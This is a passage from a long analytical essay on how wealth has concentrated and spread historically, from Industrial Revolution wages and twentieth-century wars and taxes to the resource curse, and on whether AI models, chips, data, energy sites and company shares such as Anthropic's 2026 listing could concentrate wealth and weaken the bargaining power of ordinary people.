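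*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) uses newer data and finds a much smaller gap between growth in output per worker and growth in wages. Output per worker grew by about 38 per cent between 1780 and 1840, not 46, and other estimates of wage growth over those years are as high as 35 or even 46.5 per cent. Crafts keeps the lower wage figures, but adjusts them for the prices of what workers bought when judging living standards and for the prices of what the economy produced when calculating labour's share.

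The distinction matters because cloth became cheap while food did not. If the price of cloth halves while a weaver's wage and the price of food stay the same, the weaver can buy no more bread, but his employer has to sell twice as much cloth to pay him. Living standards can therefore stagnate even if labour's share does not fall. Crafts estimates that this share rose from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860, whereas in Allen's data it fell to 44.4 per cent. Profits took a larger share of national income, but the increase came out of landowners' share.

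Crafts also points to population growth, which accelerated from about 0.36 per cent a year before 1770 to 1.13 per cent between 1770 and 1820. In earlier times, that much population growth would probably have cut wages by about a quarter, but wages rose by about 12 per cent. He therefore disagrees with Allen's view that growth favoured the rich, and sees slow productivity growth instead. He warns economists worried about AI that the period is not an example of machines taking labour's share.

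Allen and Crafts agree that pay eventually rose substantially, which was possible only because new machines still needed people to run them. But higher pay did not by itself make wealth more equal. Around 1910, after about seventy years of rising wages in Britain, the richest 1 per cent in Western countries still owned 50 to 70 per cent of all private wealth.

### How top wealth shares fell after 1914

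By the 1970s, that share had dropped to between 20 and 30 per cent. *Wealth and History* (Waldenström 2021) finds much the same path in France, Germany, Spain, Sweden, Britain and the United States. Since then, the share has stayed low in Europe but risen to almost 40 per cent in the United States.

War destroyed a great deal of property. By September 1945, Japan had lost a quarter of its physical capital, including 80 per cent of its merchant ships. In Britain, the 1,500 richest dynasties lost 59 per cent of their wealth in the First World War and 26 per cent in the Second, while the general population lost 38 per cent and 16 per cent. If the richest 1 per cent had begun with 60 per cent of all wealth and suffered the dynasties' losses in both wars, while everyone else suffered the general losses, the richest 1 per cent's share would have fallen to about 47 per cent. On this rough calculation,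 the losses of the war years explain a substantial part of the actual fall, but less than half.

War also allowed some people to profit. In Germany, the top 1 per cent's share of income rose from 18 per cent in 1914 to 23 per cent in 1917, then fell to about 11 per cent in the 1920s. Labour unions had gained strength from the war, but after 1933 the Nazi government shifted bargaining power back to employers, and the share rose again until the next war.

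Inflation ruined people who lived on fixed payments. Between 1913 and 1950, prices rose by an average of 13 per cent a year in France and 17 per cent in Germany. At 13 per cent, prices multiply about ninetyfold in 37 years, so a bond keeps only about 1 per cent of its purchasing power. Rich families owned the most bonds and other assets with fixed payments. This form of levelling required only that wealth be held as claims to fixed sums of money, so it could happen whatever the value of people's labour.

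Taxes then made large fortunes hard to rebuild. The top rate of income tax reached 94 per cent in the United States in 1944 and 97.5 per cent in Britain in 1945, and American estate taxes had top rates of 70 to 80 per cent from the 1930s. A fortune that earns and reinvests 5 per cent a year doubles in about 14 years, but if all the income is taxed at 90 per cent, doubling takes about 139 years. Few people paid the top rate on everything they earned, but even a much lower rate slows the growth of a fortune considerably.

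Waldenström considers all of this secondary and thinks the main cause was that ordinary people acquired wealth. In Human Progress' *The Rise of Wealth Equality in the West* (2024), he says that homeownership rose from 20 or 30 per cent of the population to 60 or 70 per cent during the twentieth century. Longer lives also gave people a reason to save for retirement. Homes and pension funds grew from about a quarter of private wealth in 1950 to about three-quarters today.

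A top share can fall this way without the rich losing any wealth. If they own 60 of 100 units and everyone else's holdings grow from 40 to 180, the rich still own 60 units, but their share falls from 60 to 25 per cent.

Sweden's history supports Waldenström's view, since the country stayed out of both world wars and its wealth became more equal anyway. The order of events also supports it. Until about 1950, the richest 1 per cent's share of wealth fell while the richest tenth's share hardly changed, because the first gains went to well-paid workers who already had some savings. After 1950, as more people bought homes, the share of the whole top tenth fell. Many European governments have cut taxes on the rich since about 1980, but top wealth shares there remain far below their old level.

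But growth in everyone else's savings cannot explain the fall by itself, because the share of the rich would have stayed at 60 per cent if their fortunes had grown as fast. Something must have slowed the growth of those fortunes, and war losses, inflation and taxes are the obvious candidates. Scheidel notes that the wars and the fear of communism changed policy in neutral countries too, so evidence from those countries does not settle which explanation is right. Waldenström himself says that the separate effects are difficult to identify. Both explanations can be right if shocks and taxes limited the largest fortunes while rising pay built up the small ones.

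The spread of ownership depended heavily on the value of ordinary work. Waldenström credits shorter hours, safer workplaces and better training with making workers more productive and better paid. They could save for a house or a pension only once their pay had risen.

### Conscription and taxes on the rich

Stanford News (2016) reports that before 1914, income taxes on high earners were very low even in countries where most men could vote, and inheritance taxes never exceeded 15 per cent. In *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?*, the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage examine the tax laws of twenty countries since 1800 to find out why.

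Countries that extended the vote early did not raise taxes on the rich early, as they should have if democracy had been the cause. Democracies also showed only a very weak tendency to raise taxes when inequality was high. The dates of the tax increases match the raising of mass armies much better. New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation* gives the averages for the First World War.

| Countries | Top income tax rate, 1913 | Top income tax rate, 1920 |
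|---|---|---|
| Mobilised for the war | 4% | 63% |
| Did not mobilise | 10% | 17% |

Tax rates rose by 52 percentage points more in the countries that mobilised for the First World War than in those that did not. The difference was smaller in the Second World War, partly because countries that stayed out also raised their rates sharply. In a separate study of inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000, Stasavage and Scheve again found very strong evidence that mobilisation raised taxes, and little evidence that extending the vote did.

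They explain the link by people's ideas of fairness. Some voters think everyone should pay the same tax rate, and others think people with more money should pay a higher one. In peacetime, neither side reliably wins. Conscription created an argument for taxing the rich that could persuade both. The state was forcing ordinary men to risk their lives, while owners of capital, who were often too old to fight, stayed at home and earned more from wartime demand. A heavy tax on these owners would make the sacrifice more equal. Britain's Labour Party called for a "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men.

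The correlation between mass mobilisation and higher top tax rates is better supported than the fairness explanation for it. A critical review, the Cato Institute's *Taxing the Rich*, accepts the correlation but finds the evidence for the fairness argument thin. Wartime governments' need for money could also explain the higher rates. Scheve and Stasavage reply that the countries most in need of money were not the ones that taxed the rich most.

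If Scheve and Stasavage are right, high taxes on the rich were bound to be temporary. Once the wars had passed and the debts and veterans' benefits they left had shrunk, supporters had to rely again on the older argument that the rich could afford to pay. Scheve and Stasavage do not expect the wartime argument to return, because precision weapons and drones have removed the need for the mass armies that railways made possible.

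### Votes, unions and schools

Extending the vote may have done more to raise ordinary people's earnings than to raise taxes on the rich. In Waldenström's account, the wider franchise of the 1910s and 1920s came with better schooling and stronger labour rights, which raised earnings and helped people get mortgages. It is hard to say how much of this the vote caused, since these changes happened at about the same time.

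Unions grew fastest when governments needed workers most. Membership rose sharply in Britain and the United States after both world wars, and in the United States also during the New Deal, President Roosevelt's reforms of the 1930s. Scheidel attributes the wartime growth to total war, which mobilised men as workers as well as soldiers. Unions were strongest in many rich countries just after 1945 and have declined since. Their main means of pressure, the strike, works only if employers would lose more from a stoppage than from giving way.

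Mass schooling can narrow pay gaps by making skilled workers less scarce. But the extra pay for skill also depends on what employers want, and in the United States it fell suddenly during and just after the First World War and again during the Second. Schooling changes the workforce slowly, so it can't easily explain such sudden drops. The Vietnam War also lowered the extra pay for skill, but by less. Young men enrolled in college to avoid conscription, and the additional graduates later reduced the extra pay that came with a degree.

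Fear of revolution gave governments another reason to share wealth. Scheidel cites research that links closeness to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War with more generous welfare policies. This pressure required that workers could plausibly threaten to take power, but it did not come from the value of their work. It ended with the Soviet Union.

### Why wealth is not more equal in democracies

Votes do not seem to have levelled wealth by themselves. Institutions such as slavery did affect inequality, but Fochesato and Bowles find that, once states that relied on slavery are left out, democracies do not have more equal wealth than other states. An earlier version of this research, *Ancient and historical evidence on institutions and inequality* (Fochesato and Bowles, 2022), describes wealth inequality over the past two millennia as very similar in states as different as the Ottoman Empire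 and modern democracies.

Scheve and Stasavage reach a similar conclusion in *Wealth Inequality and Democracy*. They note that voters may divide over matters other than wealth, and that some people who own nothing still consider redistribution unfair. The rich may also use their money to influence policy. This probably helps explain American tax policy, but it cannot be the only explanation, because Canada abolished its inheritance tax in 1971 and Sweden in 2004, and private money matters much less in politics in both countries. In Newswise, they stress that policy can equalise wealth and that democracies often choose not to use it. Their tax data support the first claim, since inequality tended to be lower after periods of high taxes on the rich.

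Defenders of democracy can also reply that wealth is the wrong thing to measure. If a government taxes all income at 40 per cent and shares the proceeds equally, an income Gini of 0.50 falls to 0.30. The wealth Gini stays the same, because no houses, land or shares have changed hands. A welfare state can even make measured wealth less equal, because people who expect a public pension have less reason to save.

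Waldenström finds that counting the right to future public pensions and other benefits as wealth cuts the top 1 per cent's share from 20 to 10 per cent in Sweden and from 35 to 20 per cent in the United States. Adding money hidden abroad to ordinary wealth raises the Swedish share by about four percentage points.

The reply is strong on living standards but weaker on power. People cannot sell a public pension, leave it to their children or use it to control a company, and a later government can reduce it. Benefits also need revenue. In the countries that Scheve and Stasavage studied, average tax revenue rose from 9 per cent of output in 1900 to 20 per cent in 1950 and later to 43 per cent, while tax rates on the rich rose sharply and then fell. Part of the money came from income and payroll taxes on ordinary wages, so even redistribution that people won by voting relied on most people having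 paid work.

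## Will AI be scarce and owned, as farmland was?

Bowles calls the ox-drawn plough a robot. He said in *The Work Goes On* (2024), a podcast from Princeton's Industrial Relations Section, that the plough displaced labour and also made land scarce. The comparison therefore raises the questions of who will own AI and what else will become valuable because AI can do the work.

Bowles expects AI to take over routine work and leave jobs whose quality is hard to measure, such as looking after children, guarding a building or waiting at tables. An employer cannot get such work done well just by threatening to fire people, and so has to depend on their goodwill. That would leave workers with some bargaining power, so Bowles does not predict that AI will simply repeat the plough's effect. But he was speaking in August 2024, and *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) already considers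 AI agents that could manage entire business processes. Such agents may come to do hard-to-measure work too.

### A four-part test

The theory of scarce resources implies that an input concentrates wealth under four conditions. It must limit output, since otherwise nobody will pay much for more of it. Its owner must be able to withhold it from others, it must last, and parents must be able to leave it to their children. A hunter's skill limits how much a camp eats, but it is lost when the hunter dies. Farmland under the plough met all four conditions, and the main inputs to AI meet some of them.

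| Input | Does it limit output? | Can the owner withhold it? | How long does it last? | Can heirs receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland under the plough | Yes | Yes | Indefinitely, with care | Yes |
| Model weights | Only while free models are worse | Yes, until someone publishes or leaks them | Months at the leading edge | Yes, but they soon lose their value |
| Chips and data centres | Yes, in late 2026 | Yes | A few years for chips, longer for buildings | Yes, mostly as company shares |
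| Energy and sites | In some places, and perhaps more widely later | Yes | Decades | Yes |
| Data | For some uses | Often | Some data dates quickly | Yes, mostly as company shares |
| Company shares | No, but they are claims on inputs that do | Yes | As long as the company does | Yes |

### Models

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. Producing the file can cost billions of dollars, but copying it costs almost nothing. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, and the developer can still run it too. By contrast, a farmer who wanted his neighbour's field had to buy, rent or take it, and the neighbour could then no longer use it.

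In late 2026, the best of these open-weight models were some months behind the leading closed models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also competed with one another to sell leading closed models. A company that charged a high price for last year's capability would lose customers to its rivals or to a free model. Sharp and colleagues think that if powerful agents become widely available and the price of running them keeps falling, a start-up could do work that used to require a large staff. This suggests that owning one particular model is unlikely to keep a family rich for generations.

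Having the best model may remain an advantage even as each model is overtaken. A cheap model is good enough for many tasks, but agents may also negotiate, bid and plan against one another. A small firm's free agent might draft a good contract and still get worse terms from a supplier with a better agent. Where success depends on beating a rival, cheaper access to last year's capability does not help much. Customers who can pay for many agents have a further advantage, because they can try several approaches to a hard problem at once.

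A lead in AI could also grow if each generation of models speeds up work on the next. A few months' lead could then become a much larger one, much as the first families with oxen could use them to get further ahead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI. He reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so, which is also evidence that the leaders feel insecure.

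Free weights don't make everyone equal either, because users still need computing power and engineers to run the model, and richer users can afford more of both. Renting a closed model over the internet avoids much of that expense, but the provider then decides when to change the model and who may use it.

### Chips and data centres

Computing power meets the test better than models do. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and expected to invest $720–740 billion over the year. Some of that investment is unrelated to AI, but the totals show how few companies can compete at this scale. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, the largest on record, raised about $93.5 billion, which the four companies would spend in about six weeks at their third-quarter pace.

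Anthropic rents much of its computing power. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing, and Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips.

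The same spending figures also show where the comparison with farmland fails. The four companies invested 84 per cent more than a year earlier, whereas no Mesopotamian landowner could have nearly doubled the supply of fields within walking distance of a town. If chips are very profitable, manufacturers have a strong incentive to make more of them, and the extra supply should eventually lower what chip owners can charge.

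Chips also lose value quickly. If they lose 30 per cent a year, which Albrecht considers plausible, chips worth $100 million would be worth about $17 million after five years. Someone who inherited chips and only stored them would therefore soon lose most of the inheritance.

But wealth can outlast the assets it consists of. Cattle die too, yet herders pass on wealth to their children about as reliably as plough farmers do, because new calves replace the animals that die. A data-centre company can replace its chips by spending part of its income on new ones. In the example, $30 million a year would keep its stock at $100 million. Whether chips wear out therefore matters less than whether they earn enough to pay for their replacements and leave a profit.

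So far, better AI seems to have made computing power more valuable, judging by the higher rents for Nvidia's H100 chips, much as better ploughing made land more valuable. But chipmakers can make more chips, so the high rents may last only until supply catches up.

### Data

Data is as easy to copy as a model, but many owners keep it private. Sharp and colleagues describe how this could entrench a leading company. A firm uses its private data to improve its agents, better agents attract more users, and those users generate more data. A new competitor with an equally good model might still be unable to catch up, because it has no users to learn from.

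Access to other companies' systems could matter as much as data. An agent that plans a holiday is much more useful if it can also pay for one, which requires a bank, an airline and a hotel to cooperate. Cloud providers, software platforms and financial institutions can therefore decide which agents work well. Common technical standards would weaken that control. The evidence on agents is mostly about what could happen, so it is hard to tell how far either effect has gone.

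### How scarcity can move

If models become cheap, someone else may collect the money that model owners used to make. Suppose an hour of AI work costs $4 to provide, including electricity and replacing worn-out chips, and customers will pay $10 an hour when only 100 hours are on sale. Whoever can limit sales to 100 hours can make $6 on each hour.

| What limits sales to 100 hours | Price per hour | Who gets the extra $6 |
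|---|---|---|
| Only one company has a good model | $10 | The model's owner |
| Good models are free, but few sites have enough power | $10 | The owners of those sites |
| Models and power are plentiful, but few providers have permission to operate | $10 | The permitted providers |
| Nothing | $4 | Customers, through lower prices |

In the second row, making the model free saves customers nothing. The $6 an hour that its former owner loses goes to landlords with good electricity connections. An open-weight model can therefore shift concentrated wealth from one group of owners to another.

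Energy and sites resemble farmland more closely than chips do. A good site can stay useful for decades, through many generations of chips, and its owners can leave it to their heirs. Companies can build more power stations and lay more cables, but getting the land, permits and grid connections can take years. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, which suggests that money is already not the only constraint. Fitzgerald does not say whether the delays came from power, buildings or equipment, so this is only weak evidence that energy has become the limit.

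A shortage in one region does not necessarily make land scarce everywhere. Data centres can serve distant customers, so operators can look for cheap power in many places, whereas an early farmer needed fields close to home. Site owners could collect large rents for a long time only if demand for AI grew faster than the world could connect new sites. That could happen if AI took over most work, and workers who own no land could then become worse off.

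The third row concerns law. CEPR (2020), an American economic policy institute, objects to the common claim that robots transfer income from workers to the robots' owners. It argues that owning a robot is a legal relationship rather than a technical one. Governments decide what people can own, how long patents last and who needs a licence. A licensing rule intended to make AI safer could also make licence holders rich if very few companies qualified.

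Laws often change more slowly than technology. Drawing on Marx, Bowles explains in *The Inequality Podcast* (2024), from the Stone Center for Research on Wealth Inequality and Mobility, that one person can adopt a better tool alone, but a new institution needs many people to agree. Property rules written for factories and songs could therefore govern AI for years, whether or not anyone would choose them for AI.

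### Intellectual property

Bowles thinks the most important of these rules are the ones that turn knowledge into private property. In his talk *Kudunomics* (2009), he compares a good idea to a kudu, a large African antelope. Both are hard to catch, hard to keep from others and wasteful not to share. Zuckerman (2009) reports in *Samuel Bowles introduces Kudunomics* that a hunt by the Hadza of Tanzania has about a 3 per cent chance of success, but a kudu provides about 160,000 calories, more than one family can eat before the meat spoils. About two-thirds of the meat goes to people outside the hunter's immediate family.

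Ideas do not spoil, but sharing them is even easier, because the person who gives one away still has it. Patents and copyright let an owner charge for it anyway. Zuckerman's notes mention a CD that sold for $20 and cost $0.85 to copy. In DeLong's summary of a November 2025 talk, Bowles compares intellectual property to slavery. Slavery turned people's ability to work into property that owners could sell and bequeath, and in this account intellectual property does something similar to knowledge. The comparison is about how law creates heritable wealth. Bowles suspects that an economy based on knowledge and care could become more equal if people resisted turning knowledge into property.

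The usual defense of exclusive rights is that they pay for invention. In one of Zuckerman's examples, the first copy of a computer operating system costs $50 million and each later copy costs $3. If the developer sells 10 million copies, it must charge $8 each to break even. At $3 it never recovers the $50 million, and at $20 it makes a profit of $120 million. But if nine similar projects cost as much and produced nothing, the successful product would have to sell for $53 a copy to pay for all ten. An outsider who saw only that product could easily mistake a necessary reward for a monopoly profit, or the reverse.

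Bowles accepts that people need a reason to create knowledge. He notes that the Aché of Paraguay do not let hunters eat their own catch, yet the men still hunt. Admiration or a sense of duty might explain this, and governments can also pay for research directly. But AI, unlike hunting, requires expensive data centres. Reputation alone is unlikely to raise the sums that companies now spend on AI, so a society that abolished exclusive rights would have to find that money elsewhere.

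To study when private ownership prevails, Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi built a simulation of 25 groups with 20 members each. Some members defended whatever they possessed, some shared, and some shared and punished those who did not. When it was clear who owned what, defending possessions soon became the norm. When ownership was unclear, groups kept shifting between the two kinds of sharing. The model is too simple to forecast anything about AI, but it shows that private ownership depends partly on how easily people can tell who owns something and enforce that ownership.

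Closed AI models meet that condition better than songs do, because customers can use a model without receiving its weights, whereas listeners need a copy of a song to hear it. The developer can keep the weights secret on guarded computers, even without a patent. Weakening patents would therefore do little to spread closed models unless governments also made companies publish the weights. Copyright can even work against AI companies, because writers and musicians can use it to demand payment for training data. Bowles's argument applies more directly to new drugs or designs that AI helps to invent, since competitors can often copy those once they are on sale.

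### Who owns the companies

Shares let an investor own a changing collection of models, chips, data and contracts without knowing which will be scarce next year. They are also easy to inherit. If AI concentrates wealth, it will probably do so largely through shares, which are already very unequally owned.

According to the World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest tenth of the world's people own three-quarters of all wealth and the poorer half own 2 per cent. The richest 0.001 per cent, fewer than 60,000 people, increased their share from almost 4 per cent in 1995 to more than 6 per cent. The largest fortunes have grown by about 8 per cent a year since the 1990s, nearly twice as fast as the wealth of the poorer half. That gap is wider than the two percentage points a year that Trammell and Patel used as an illustration, though some of the people at the top have changed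 over that time. Wealth remains more concentrated in the United States than in Europe.

AI companies did not create this distribution, and their founders' fortunes are still small compared with the total wealth of the richest people. Anthropic's seven founders together held shares worth about $142 billion just after the listing, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) puts the average wealth of the richest 0.001 per cent at almost $1.2 billion, which implies a total of roughly $70 trillion. The founders' shares would be about 0.2 per cent of that. Gains in the value of large, established technology companies probably matter more for now.

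Anthropic is nevertheless a useful example of who gains when an AI company grows quickly. Investors valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at about $1.1 trillion after it listed in November 2026. Most of that increase went to people and firms who could buy shares before the public. Iconiq, an investment firm that has put in more than $6 billion since 2025, had a stake worth more than $26 billion. Amazon and Google together held shares worth $316 billion, more than twice as much as the founders.

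The suppliers' position is especially strong. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google bought about $10 billion more in shares at the time of the listing, and the chip company Broadcom bought about $1 billion. Broadcom already supplied Anthropic with computing equipment and offered to lend it money towards the rent, so it can earn from the equipment, the loan and the shares. If profits move from models to computing power, companies in this position lose on their shares but earn more from computing power.

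Ownership also extends beyond the founders. Anyone with a pension invested in American shares probably owned a little of Anthropic through Amazon and Google, which are listed companies, even before Anthropic itself listed in November 2026. Pension funds and small savers can now buy its shares directly. *Who owns the robots rules the world* presents this kind of ownership as a remedy, because workers who own part of the machines that replace them can live partly on the machines' earnings. Pensions also helped to spread wealth in the twentieth century, although workers paid for them out of rising wages.

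So far, the listing has spread ownership only a little. Anthropic had an estimated 16.9 billion shares based on its filing, including those that options and convertible loans could create, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. The offering covered about 1.1 billion shares at $83 each, or between 6 and 7 per cent of the company. If American households bought all of them in the same proportions as they hold other listed shares, the poorer half would own less than $1 billion of the $93.5 billion offered. Indirect holdings through pension funds would add to that, but people with higher pay usually have larger pensions.

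Anthropic's founders may give away most of their wealth. Each has pledged 80 per cent of their shares to philanthropy, which would leave about $4 billion of a $20 billion holding, but the pledges are not legally binding. The company has also put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $72 billion at $85 a share, into a public benefit fund.

Control of Anthropic is much more concentrated than ownership. The seven founders own about 10 per cent of the company, but a single special share gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A majority of the founders decides how to cast those votes, so any four of them can outvote every other shareholder, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Together, those four would own less than 6 per cent of the company.

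The founders' children do not simply inherit this control as they would a field. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that once enough founders have left, a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, will run the company. Heirs could then be very rich without being in charge. A pension fund that buys Anthropic shares gets a claim on future profits, but it cannot outvote the founders on how the company uses its AI.

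## What happens when the powerful need less labour?

Even the founders who control Anthropic need engineers, customers and a government that protects their property. Rulers and owners have nearly always depended on many other people, and several writers think this is a large part of why they shared what they had. The argument has three steps:

1. Rulers and owners shared wealth and power partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
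2. Transformative AI could do most of what they needed people for.
3. The pressure to share would therefore weaken.

History gives some support to the idea that the powerful shared wealth partly because they needed people's labour. Workers gained from the Black Death where landlords had to compete for them, governments taxed the rich most heavily when they needed mass armies, and ancient rulers who drew their income from mines or trade routes tended to be more autocratic. But if rulers also shared because of beliefs, laws or fear of revolt, those reasons would remain unless AI weakened them too.

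### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

Bowles compares AI to the ox-drawn plough. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, think AI is more like coal or oil, because it takes enormous investment to develop, a few companies and states will probably control it, and those who collect the income won't need a productive population.

Drago and Laine argue that states and corporations care about ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they affect who stays in power, through votes or credible threats. A state that taxes a varied economy gains from good schools, roads and courts because these make its citizens more productive. If most revenue came from AI, that return would disappear. Drago and Laine call the resulting incentive to stop investing in people the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of some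 mineral-rich countries to stay poor or badly governed.

Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse, because oil states still need people to run their armies and offices and have to plan for when the oil runs out. They also doubt that a preference for human workers would help much. Parents may always want human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has less reason to pay for schools. Their claim is about incentives, and Drago told the Limitless Podcast that governments and companies would not be guaranteed to neglect people.

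*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think the second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

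AI would first make the powerful less dependent on people's labour, and it would then become harder to steer the outcome deliberately. A company that replaced its workers could use the extra profit to lobby for rules that let it replace more of them. Voters might try to stop this, but they would have less money and might get much of their information from AI systems. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet even their basic needs.

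The two accounts differ over who would end up in charge. Drago and Laine expect people to control the AI, at least for a while, and to become something like a permanent aristocracy. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners could lose control too, because a company or state that insisted on human oversight would fall behind rivals that did not. Both accounts need AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. That progress might be disrupted if most people were losing their income and influence.

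### Oil and democracy

Oil states offer a partial test of the first step, because their governments receive a large income that few of their people helped to produce. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) reviews the research and finds strong evidence that oil helps autocracies survive. Countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic between 1960 and 1979, but after 1979 countries without oil were almost three times as likely to do so. Most studies explain this by saying that a ruler with oil income can cut taxes and spend more on favours and public services, so fewer people demand a say in government. Some rulers also spend more on repression or on keeping the army loyal.

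Taxes may also affect how closely people watch their government. In a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, people monitored officials more after a taxation treatment, but not after a windfall treatment. So a government that stops taxing people may need them less and also hear fewer complaints from them.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion about oil in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that oil states differ from other states in many ways, such as history and culture, that could explain their politics. They therefore used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of anything about the country that stays constant. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, only 8 seemed to become less democratic as resource income rose, while 19 seemed to become more democratic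 and 26 showed no clear pattern.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis with the same data. They point out that no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, so more than a century of the data cannot show the effects of oil wealth. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. When Andersen and Ross let the effect of oil change around 1980, they found no curse before that date and a clear one after it.

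Andersen and Ross also object that Haber and Menaldo had no comparison group. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other states became much more so. Oil's effect on democracy is still modest on average. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 to 4.7 points out of 100 over five years, depending on whether one dates the change to 1980 or 1984. Andersen and Ross think nationalisation caused the change but say they cannot prove it.

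In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner doubt that the pattern is general even after 1980. Latin American oil producers became democratic, while those in the Middle East stayed autocratic. Smith and Waldner argue that the curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula and disappears after a correction for survivorship bias in the small Gulf states. Elsewhere, oil may even have helped some new democracies last.

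Together these studies support a limited version of the first step. Income that does not depend on the population seems to help some autocrats resist pressure to share power, but it does not reliably turn democracies into autocracies. Ross finds mixed results for democracies. Some studies suggest that oil stabilises them, while others find no effect or harm only to poor democracies with weak institutions.

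Before the 1970s, oil profits went first to private companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil held back democracy only once governments received the money. Income from AI would also go first to private companies. A government that taxed those companies heavily, or owned them, would be more like a modern oil state, even if it meant to share the proceeds. But theories of the resource curse are mostly about rulers, and they offer little guidance on companies rich enough to influence governments.

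### Norway, Botswana and the order of events

Two autocracies with similar resource income can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both of which received slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people remained extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog expect oil-rich rulers to neglect their people by default, but to spend more on welfare when they see a threat to their rule.

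Norway's government shared the country's oil income even though it did not fear revolt as an autocrat might. The economist Steinar Holden points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and active news media, long before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

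Norway's government has also never stopped needing its taxpayers. Oil companies pay a marginal tax rate of 78 per cent, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* (2025). The Norwegian Government's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) puts the state's net income from petroleum at about 664 billion kroner in 2025. But Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus* reports that other taxes came to just over 40 per cent of the mainland economy's output. That is about 1,800 billion kroner, more than two and a half times the petroleum income. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can manage a windfall well while most adults work and pay tax, but not what would happen if they no longer did.

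Botswana is a harder case for the resource curse, because it was very poor at independence in 1966, with 12 kilometres of paved road and 22 university graduates. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001), in *An African Success Story*, report that it then grew by 7.7 per cent a year until 1998, faster than any other country, while diamonds came to provide about 40 per cent of output. It held free elections and avoided the civil wars that other African countries fought over minerals.

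Acemoglu and colleagues suggest several reasons. Botswana's chiefs had long faced criticism at a public assembly called the kgotla, and British rule was too light to destroy such customs. After independence, the elite owned cattle and wanted secure property rights. Diamonds then brought in so much money that no powerful group wanted to risk a fight over it. *Treasure Not Found in the Ground*, which compares Botswana with oil-rich Gabon, instead traces the crucial differences to British and French colonial policy. In both explanations, the institutions predate the diamond wealth.

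It is unclear how much the kgotla restrained anyone. *Rock the Kgotla?* (2013) cites scholars who see it as a rubber stamp for the elite's decisions, at least in recent times. Botswana's institutions also did little for equality. The country's income Gini was 0.56 in the mid-1980s and 0.54 in the early 1990s, about as high as South Africa's. Good institutions can keep a small group from stealing a windfall and still leave a country very unequal.

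### How much governments depend on taxing work

Governments in rich countries still depend heavily on people's earnings. In the 38 mostly rich countries covered by the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025*, taxes on personal income supplied almost a quarter of tax revenue in 2023. Social security contributions, which employers and workers pay mainly on wages, supplied roughly another quarter. Some personal income tax falls on pensions and investments, so work directly provided somewhat less than half of the total. Taxes on company profits provided 11.9 per cent.

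Wages also pay for much of the spending that governments tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that transformative AI could erode both labour income and human consumption as tax bases. That has not begun, and the OECD (2025) reports that social security contributions rose as a share of output in 26 of 36 countries between 2023 and 2024, and that personal income tax revenue rose in 28. Long (2026), writing for a technology-policy institute, denies that AI will shrink labour's share of income and advises governments not to change their tax systems on the assumption that it will.

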